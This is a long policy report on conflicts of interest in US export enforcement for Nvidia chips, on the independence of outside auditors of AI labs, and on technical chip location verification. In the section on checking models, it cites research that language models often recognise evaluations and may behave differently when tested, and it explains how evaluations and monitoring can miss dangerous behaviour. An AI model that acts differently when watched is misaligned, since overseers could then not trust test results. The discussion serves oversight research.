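Teter's job was part of the problem. He oversaw Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to the AFP report *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The same person therefore asked BIS about a customer under investigation, lobbied the government for Nvidia and decided whether to cut the customer off. A compliance chief with no lobbying duties would have had less reason to call Kessler.

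### The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. It gave no reason, but the resignation followed press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang and about a suspected foreign intelligence effort aimed at him. Singapore's government says its own inquiry into her is not about espionage.

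Eleven days later Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, though its chair had recently said that it "does not intend" to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" that reassured them about national security. It did not name the officials.

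The board also created a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to another board committee. Both changes would let staff bypass an executive who wants to keep a doubtful customer. Nvidia's later description of a new compliance post suggests that the compliance chief will also answer to the chief executive, which would weaken this protection.

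A separate committee of independent directors is still investigating the reports about Huang. The board reinstated him before the committee finished, so the committee must now investigate a sitting chief executive, and every director has already voted confidence in him. The committee could still find against him, but that would embarrass the people it reports to.

### Criticism of the Commerce Department

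Some criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concerns delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Singaporean officials complained that they had asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

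The department says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules". The joint statement credits the investigation to the department's "excellent work" under Lutnick and cites 17 people charged in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those prosecutions are good evidence that the government pursues smugglers in general, but little evidence of how it handled this case, since a department can be strict with most companies and slow with one that has powerful friends.

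As of 7 December 2026, the American and Singaporean investigations were still active and no one had been charged, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. In response to the criticism of delay, the Senate Banking Committee plans to question Lutnick on 17 December. Attorney General Todd Blanche has denied that his department is investigating Lutnick.

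### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a framework that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the ruling family and the country's national security adviser. American intelligence officials had earlier worried about G42's links to the Chinese company Huawei. G42 said in 2024 that it had cut back its ties to China.

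The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a firm belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The two sides signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and did not announce it. House Oversight Democrats (2026) and colleagues on other committees wrote to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general that, of the first $250 million, about $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, the president's special envoy. Two G42 executives also joined World Liberty's five-member board.

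The letter describes a second deal, made shortly before the chip agreement. MGX, an investment firm co-owned by G42, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The deal helped World Liberty because the issuer of such a currency can earn interest on the dollars that back it.

World Liberty denies that the investment had anything to do with the chip decision. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has said that he is not involved in business deals that would conflict with his duties, and that Witkoff complies with ethics rules.

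#### Why the order of events proves little

An investment followed by a favourable decision could be a bribe or a coincidence. The less likely the decision was without a bribe, the stronger the evidence of one. Suppose a government would always approve a certain kind of chip sale if bribed, and would approve it 80% of the time otherwise. Approval is then only 1.25 times as likely with a bribe as without one, which is weak evidence. If the government would approve only 10% of such sales without a bribe, the ratio rises to ten.

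The approval seems to have been fairly likely. The administration wanted other countries to build on American chips instead of Huawei's, and the UAE had money and electricity for large data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised equally large purchases by G42 and by Humain, a Saudi company with no known stake in World Liberty. But the Trump family business also has property deals in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison is imperfect.

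The letter's 15 signatories asked the inspector general eight sets of questions, and the answers to several would help show what the government would have done without the investment. They asked whether the policy came from the White House or from Commerce, whether BIS assessed the risks beforehand, whether any agency objected, and whether career staff made the final licensing decisions. A written assessment from before the investment that recommended the sale would be strong evidence against an exchange. An abrupt change of policy that no expert had recommended would be evidence of one, though not proof. The inspector general can answer only some of these questions, because the office oversees the Commerce Department and has no authority over the White House.

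### Lobbying, friendship, conflict of interest and bribery in law

Lobbying is legal, and companies often have information that regulators need. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, registered lobbyists must report every quarter which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted, but not which officials they met. The act also exempts contacts with an agency about that agency's law enforcement investigations. Teter's emails about Megaspeed would therefore probably not have appeared in any lobbying report.

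Teter described a different kind of influence in his testimony about the H200 chip. He said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for sales to China. Teter showed them to Chinese buyers including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between US government departments. The committee's summary says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, a hostile description of proposing edits. Regulators need to know whether buyers will accept a condition. But nobody outside this conversation could see and answer the buyers' edits, whereas rival companies and independent experts can see and answer public comments on a BIS rule.

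Friendship between an official and a company executive is also legal. Under federal ethics rules, officials should consider stepping aside from a case if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The rules list relatives, household members and recent employers as examples of ties that could raise such doubt. Friends fall under the general test, so the decision to step aside depends largely on the official's own judgement. The rules do not cover friendships between executives, such as the heads of a chip maker and its customer, so only company policy can address those.

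A conflict of interest exists when officials can affect their own finances through their work, whether or not they do anything wrong. Federal law makes it a crime for most executive branch officials to take part in a specific matter in which they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest, but Congress exempted the president and vice-president. A licensing officer whose family had sold a large stake in its business to a chip buyer's owner would have to stay out of the buyer's application, but Trump did not have to.

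The Constitution forbids federal office-holders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. It is unsettled whether that ban covers an investment by a foreign royal's private firm in an office-holder's family company. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels in his first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what the ban covers.

To prove bribery, prosecutors must show an exchange in which someone gave or accepted something of value with the intention of influencing an official act. The money can go to a relative or a company instead of the official. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting or making a call is not, by itself, an official act. Permission to contact the enforcement staff would therefore not be enough, even if someone had paid for it. Nobody has reported a payment to an official in the Megaspeed case.

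The UAE case involves large payments and a clearly official decision, but evidence that one was given for the other is missing and would be hard to obtain. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity for many official acts and limited the use of their private records and their advisers' testimony to prove a bribe. At this level, rules that apply before a decision therefore matter more than the threat of prosecution afterwards.

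### Keeping a record of contacts

In the formal hearings of many US agencies, an official who receives a private message about the merits of a case must put it on the public record. Congress exempted export controls from those procedures, but BIS could adopt a similar rule requiring anyone who receives an outside message about an open investigation or licence application to log who sent it, what they wanted and who approved the contact. The inspector general would receive a copy immediately, and BIS could publish the log once the case was closed.

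In the Megaspeed case, a contact log would have recorded when Teter first called Kessler and how Kessler replied, details that now depend on memory and unnamed sources. If companies made such contacts on 5% of the 30,500 applications that BIS handles each year, and each entry took ten minutes, the log would need only about 250 hours of staff time a year.

A corrupt official would leave the most important contacts out of their log. Requiring companies to keep a matching log would help, because investigators could compare the two logs as economists compare export and import records. Both sides might still agree to leave out a conversation at a dinner. The rule works best when at least one person involved is honest, like the BIS staff who reportedly forwarded Teter's emails.

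Nvidia's block on Megaspeed should also have left a government record. If sellers had to notify BIS within a few days of barring a customer, there would be no dispute over whether the block came in June or October, and BIS could warn the server makers. Sellers might become slower to bar customers if reporting drew attention to their earlier sales, so BIS would have to count a prompt report in the seller's favour.

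The UAE investment did not appear on financial disclosure forms, which list an official's assets and income but not other investors in a family company. A rule requiring senior officials to disclose within 30 days any large foreign investment in a business they or their close relatives own would have revealed the World Liberty deal by late February 2025, well before the chip agreement. Congress and the departments reviewing the sale would then have had time to ask about it.

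### Stepping aside

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest hands a decision to someone else. At Nvidia, a rule could have required Jensen Huang to tell the board about a close personal relationship with a customer's chief executive and to stay out of matters involving that customer. Teter would then have known how to treat a request that came out of a meeting between the two. Under such a rule, Huang would have to disclose only that the relationship exists.

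Recusal would have done less inside BIS. Nobody has reported that Kessler had a financial interest in Megaspeed, and taking calls from major exporters is part of his job. His familiarity with Nvidia's general counsel might have justified passing the case to a deputy, but a head of BIS who recused himself whenever he knew a chip company's lawyer would have to step aside from many chip cases. Deputies may also guess what their superior wants. In Illinois, the inspector who owed his post to George Ryan protected him with little instruction.

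A president cannot easily step aside from an agreement with a foreign government, and no official below the president is independent of him. The alternative is to remove the conflict by selling the asset or putting it in a blind trust, whose manager does not tell the owner what it holds. Several earlier presidents used blind trusts voluntarily. A trust would not have been enough here if the family had kept running World Liberty and its main investors were publicly known. The remedy would then have had to be a sale or a ban on such investments while Trump was in office. That would be costly for a family with many businesses, and Congress would have to pass a law that the president could veto.

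### Decisions that one person cannot make alone

A political appointee should not be able to stop an investigation without recording a reason. Before pausing a case, BIS could require a written request from the Justice Department that sets a date for reviewing the pause and is copied to the inspector general. The request could remain secret while the criminal case continued. It could also list the work BIS may continue, such as deciding whether to blacklist the company, so that a suspected smuggler could not keep buying chips during a criminal inquiry lasting several years.

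The normal licensing process spreads decisions across four departments, but it offers little protection when the president has already decided. Once he had announced a framework with the UAE, a licensing officer who recommended denial would have been opposing a presidential agreement. The last appeal in the process also goes to the president.

Arms sales offer one model for an outside check. The president must notify Congress before approving large sales, usually 30 days in advance, and Congress can vote to block them. The same rule for chips would have forced the administration to describe and defend the UAE sale before issuing licences. It would add a month to deals that take years to carry out. The rule would give Congress little power to block sales, because a president can veto the resolution and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. It would mainly help by letting members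 demand risk assessments and ask about financial ties while the answers could still affect the decision.

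## Outside auditors and licences for AI models

Exporting advanced chips often requires a government licence, but an American company can release an AI model without one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of the most advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the government asks companies for early access to their models, with the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, playing a central part.

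Private auditors and evaluators therefore do much of the outside checking. How far to trust them depends on who chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, and on who sees their reports. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord. It has four layers, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator independently checks this too. A committee of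 independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord remains voluntary, though its signatories described it as "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

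This order could compromise the auditors. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will apply, so it may well ask the auditor to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively. She also points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does have these gaps.

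Under the accord, the company picks the auditor. No rule covers who pays or can dismiss the auditor, so the company will presumably do both. The report goes to the company's directors, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors who review Meta's audits owe their seats to him. A board committee can still help when managers hide a problem from the directors, but it is a poor safeguard when the directors would also prefer not to know.

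### Evidence from bond ratings

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, and their history shows what can happen when the source of their fees changes. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but were paid by opposite sides.

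Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the borrower was weaker.

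A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P may also have learned more about companies once they became its customers, but better information would not obviously favour the bonds with the highest fees. Still, the study covers one change at one agency, and the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before.

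AI auditors may face more pressure than the rating agencies did. S&P had thousands of possible customers, while only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor that upsets one of them could lose a large part of the market. Investors could also compare ratings with later defaults and stop trusting an agency that was often wrong. Outsiders can't check an AI auditor's record this way if only company boards see its reports.

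After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent board would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The commission published its study in 2012 but did not introduce the system. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, even though this conflict of interest has been well known for decades.

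### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI products and general-purpose models. Makers of some "high-risk" products, such as certain facial recognition systems, may need a certificate from a conformity assessment body, an organisation approved by a national authority. Makers of many other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can assess their own systems.

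A company that needs a certificate chooses and pays its assessor, as drivers do at New York's emissions-testing garages. But the Act makes it harder to shop around. The applicant must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another assessor, and an assessor that refuses a certificate must tell the others. Assessors also may not sell consultancy services that could compromise their independence.

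The most powerful general-purpose models do not need a certificate before release, but their developers must assess the risks themselves and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can test a model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

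When the EU's AI Office orders a test, the developer doesn't pick, pay or dismiss the tester. But the office orders tests only when it lacks information or suspects a serious risk. Routine evaluations fall under the EU's voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign it promise to use outside evaluators in many cases, but they choose the evaluators themselves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

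### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace of progress across the industry.

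*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal for government agencies, or private organisations they license, to test every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Evaluators embedded in a company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

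| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | No rule; presumably the company | A committee of the company's board | No rule; presumably the company |
| EU certificate for a high-risk product | The company, from an approved list | The company | The company; authorities and other assessors learn of refusals | The company can change assessor; a national authority can withdraw its approval |
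| Test ordered by the EU AI Office | The AI Office | The European Commission | The AI Office | The AI Office |
| California's law | The company, if it wants an auditor | The company | The public learns how far the company used outside evaluators | The company |
| Amodei's plan | A government agency does the test or licenses the tester | Depends on the law Congress writes | Regulators and evaluators get sensitive details | The government can withdraw a licence; the rest depends on the law |

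David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. A leading company can gain from regulation that burdens its rivals more. If mandatory tests cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a company with revenue of $100 million. A speed limit on the whole industry could also protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was ahead.

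Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, a power that a company hoping to control its regulator would be unlikely to propose. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. These delays are some evidence that Amodei is sincere, though Anthropic chose them itself and can drop them. Even a sincere proposal can turn into a law that favours the company behind it.

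Whether Sacks is right depends on the details of the law. A law that applied only to the largest developers would not burden small rivals much. It would be capture if the law let Anthropic's staff write the tests or licensed only evaluators that already worked with Anthropic, or if an agency blocked a competitor's model on vague grounds and let Anthropic's through. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, but the term "unacceptable risk" would still leave officials a lot of discretion.

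Other critics object to Amodei's role in writing the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, though Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to a September version. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all, an objection that applies more to the White House Accord than to mandatory testing by a government agency.

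Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from a company's staff, so a company whose employees are afraid to talk can weaken an evaluation without dismissing the evaluator. A dispute at OpenAI raised this concern in October 2026. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press.

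The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

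Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he was not supposed to. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the messages and the policies. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this risk by listing what staff may share and through which channels. An employee who followed it would have a defence, and a company with a real leak could point to the rule the employee broke. California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, so staff whose job is to inform them may have less protection than staff who report to the government.

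### Rules for independent evaluators

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to use several evaluators that the companies do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and to pay them whatever they find. Evaluators would have the same access as a highly privileged employee and could speak directly to the board. They could also publish their findings after a time-limited review, in which the company could remove only certain sensitive material, such as trade secrets and security details.

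A ban on payment for favourable findings would not be enough. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a company and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report at the end of the first year could cost it $20 million in later fees, even though no contract links its pay to its conclusions. The letter's signatories seem to recognise this, since they also ask for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A fixed contract that the company could end only with a regulator's consent would provide that, and so would a common fund that all AI companies paid into.

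Relying on a developer for access can weaken an auditor's independence, just as relying on it for money can. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A company that disliked METR's last report could invite another evaluator next time without having to dismiss METR.

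The letter calls for protecting evaluators but does not mention retaliation against employees who talk to them, a gap that the OpenAI dispute exposed three weeks later. It also doesn't address evaluators' staff who hope to work for the company they are assessing. A cooling-off period could help, but it might deter people with the skills an evaluator needs.

Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation groups, which would get more work if companies followed the signatories' advice. But their conditions are much stricter than the accord's, and some, such as the ban on other significant dealings with AI companies, would lose them business. Evaluators have also started to adopt a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful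 oversight.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Some proposals would give private organisations a larger role than auditing. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that a government should set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

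Two 2025 proposals, California's bill SB 813 and Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make such a scheme voluntary and give companies that join protection from some lawsuits. The scheme is attractive because private organisations can pay engineers more than a government can, and can change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law.

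One objection is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator, which could happen even if every regulator were honest. Suppose five regulators each have an 80% chance of rejecting a certain unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the government assigned one of them, the model would have a 20% chance of passing. If the company could try all five in turn and needed only one approval, the chance would be 67%. If it had to publish all five opinions instead, the chance that all were favourable would be about 1 in 3,000. Real regulators would make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

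Lawmakers could prevent this by adopting the EU's rules on repeat applications and refusals, or by assigning regulators at random. But random assignment would remove most of the competition for customers that is supposed to make private regulators efficient. A compromise would be to have regulators compete for licences, which the government would award based on their past accuracy, and then assign AI companies to the winners by lottery.

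The threat of losing a licence is also weaker when there are few regulators. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and losing another would have caused serious disruption. A government with three licensed AI regulators might hesitate to revoke one's licence. It could make the threat more credible by keeping a public team that could take over the work.

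### Why models are harder to check than smoke

All these schemes need a way to check whether an auditor's report was true. In Gujarat, a second team went to the same chimney, used the same kind of instrument and compared the reading with a legal limit. A second team testing an AI model may get a different result even if both teams report honestly.

The result of a test for dangerous abilities depends on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack when asked directly but succeed with better instructions, extra software tools or more time. A tester who wants to please a company can therefore stop early without falsifying anything. If a second team later finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, unskilled or short of time.

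Dangerous behaviour can also be rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 uses on average. An honest tester who tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, while one who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Punishing the first tester for missing it would be unfair, but a dishonest tester who saw the behaviour and deleted the record would look the same.

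Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance. Two honest teams could therefore agree and both be wrong about how the model will behave after release.

A model is easier to check than smoke in one respect, because a company can store an exact copy for another team to test months later. The company would have to deposit the copy somewhere it could not alter it, and the first tester would have to record every test, including the failed ones. A second team could then repeat the tests and see whether the first had left anything out. Someone would also need to confirm that the company had released the version it deposited, with the same safeguards switched on.

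The company's controls are easier to check than the model's hidden abilities. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's monitoring system catches 95% of forbidden requests. A second auditor could send 100 similar requests without warning and count how many the system catches. If it caught only 60, chance could not explain the gap, though the company might have changed the system in between. A regulator could reward auditors for accuracy on measurements like these, as in Gujarat. But a second measurement cannot determine whether 95% is good enough for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Under the White House Accord, the company itself decides that.

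## Technical checks on chips and the people who run them

A machine can help establish whether a chip is in Malaysia or China because that is a matter of fact, unlike whether an AI model is safe enough to release, which is a matter of judgement. At present, a BIS officer finds out where chips are by travelling to the site, counting servers and reading serial numbers off stickers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies also relied on people, using employees who followed chips from the factory to the customer and accounted for every sealed crate, a method that was expensive and "prone to potential abuse".

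Technology could do much of the counting and reading, so a bribed inspector would have less to lie about. But it can't determine whether a buyer is genuine or how they will use the chips.

### How a chip can show where it is

*Location verification* uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. It has four steps:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
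2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so this time puts a cap on the chip's distance.
4. The regulator or seller compares the cap with the site the buyer declared.

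Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, about 30 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip replies in 3 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the landmark. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip is not in Shenzhen, though it could be in another Malaysian data centre.

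A slow reply proves much less. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Johor on a busy network. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests using past measurements from each landmark to estimate the most likely location.

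Measuring signal delays can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. Satellite positioning is more precise, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers it easier to fake, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours measuring delays. Well-resourced adversaries might still fake a chip's location.

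### Registries, keys and seals

A *chip registry* is a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and approved site. Without one, a regulator can't tell which chips should be responding. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that BIS set one up and use it to pick chips at random for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office, where staff would examine it and send it back.

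A few requests could reveal a large diversion. If a buyer had sold 30% of its chips to China, ten random requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had sold only 5%, the chance would be 40%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips a year. At a site of 2,000 chips, ten requests a year would more than double that number, but the total would still be small.

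*Secure identity keys* are the secret keys chips use to sign their replies. If someone copied a key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the key has to stay inside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes another way to identify a chip, by the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in it.

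A *tamper-evident seal* breaks or changes visibly when someone opens a container. The sender puts a numbered seal on a crate of servers and records the number, and the recipient checks that the same seal has arrived intact. Seals are useful during shipping and storage, when the chips are switched off and can't respond to a landmark. But an intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the crate since the sender closed it. Someone still has to confirm what the sender put inside, and the recipient has to report a broken seal.

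### What an inspector would have seen

In the Supermicro case, smugglers allegedly showed inspectors replica servers with genuine-looking serial numbers. The tools would have differed in how much they revealed.

| Tool | What the inspector would have learned |
|---|---|
| Registry alone | The numbers on the stickers match the list, so the replicas might pass |
| Signed challenge | The replicas cannot answer, because they contain no working chip |
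| Location check | The real chips are silent, or their replies do not place them near the declared site |
| Seals | Seals on the real servers' casings are missing, or show damage if someone has moved them |
| Random return | The buyer has to produce a genuine chip within two days |

The signed challenge gives the clearest result. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with a signed reply from a running chip. The inspector would not have needed to test all 2,107 servers that the 2025 audit recorded. Even if only a tenth had been replicas, a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. But the servers were in warehouses, where even genuine ones might have had no power, so the inspector would have needed a way to switch them on.

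With a registry and regular location checks, BIS might not have had to wait for an inspection. It could have given the buyer 90 days to install each server and connect it to a landmark, then investigated any that had not connected. A missed deadline alone would not prove smuggling, since construction delays can keep real chips in storage for months.

None of these tools would have identified the man who allegedly posed as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials before an inspection, so officers can check them at the door.

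### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a program for monitoring its chips, which it presented as an optional service for data centre operators. The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's machines and sends data to a service that Nvidia operates. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the program can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

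On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

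The program has a significant gap on older chips. According to Nvidia's technical description, it can monitor Hopper chips but can confirm a chip's identity with a signed reply only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H200, which the January 2026 rule made eligible for sale to China, is a Hopper chip. Hopper hardware may still be able to support location checks, since developers have tested a rudimentary one on the H100, another Hopper chip. The B300 chips in the Taiwanese case are Blackwell chips, so the program could have covered them if the buyer had installed it.

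No company or agency appears to have published a field test showing how often location checks raise false alarms or miss diverted chips. The 100,000 chips in Nvidia's program are weak evidence because their owners mostly joined by choice and had little reason to cheat. By comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, though such estimates are very uncertain.

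Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who, with two colleagues at CSET, compared five kinds of location check. They concluded that only physical inspections and delay measurements were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. They rejected mail-in inspections as insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective. Which assessment is right probably depends on whether embassy staff could recognise a convincing replica, which nobody seems to have tested.

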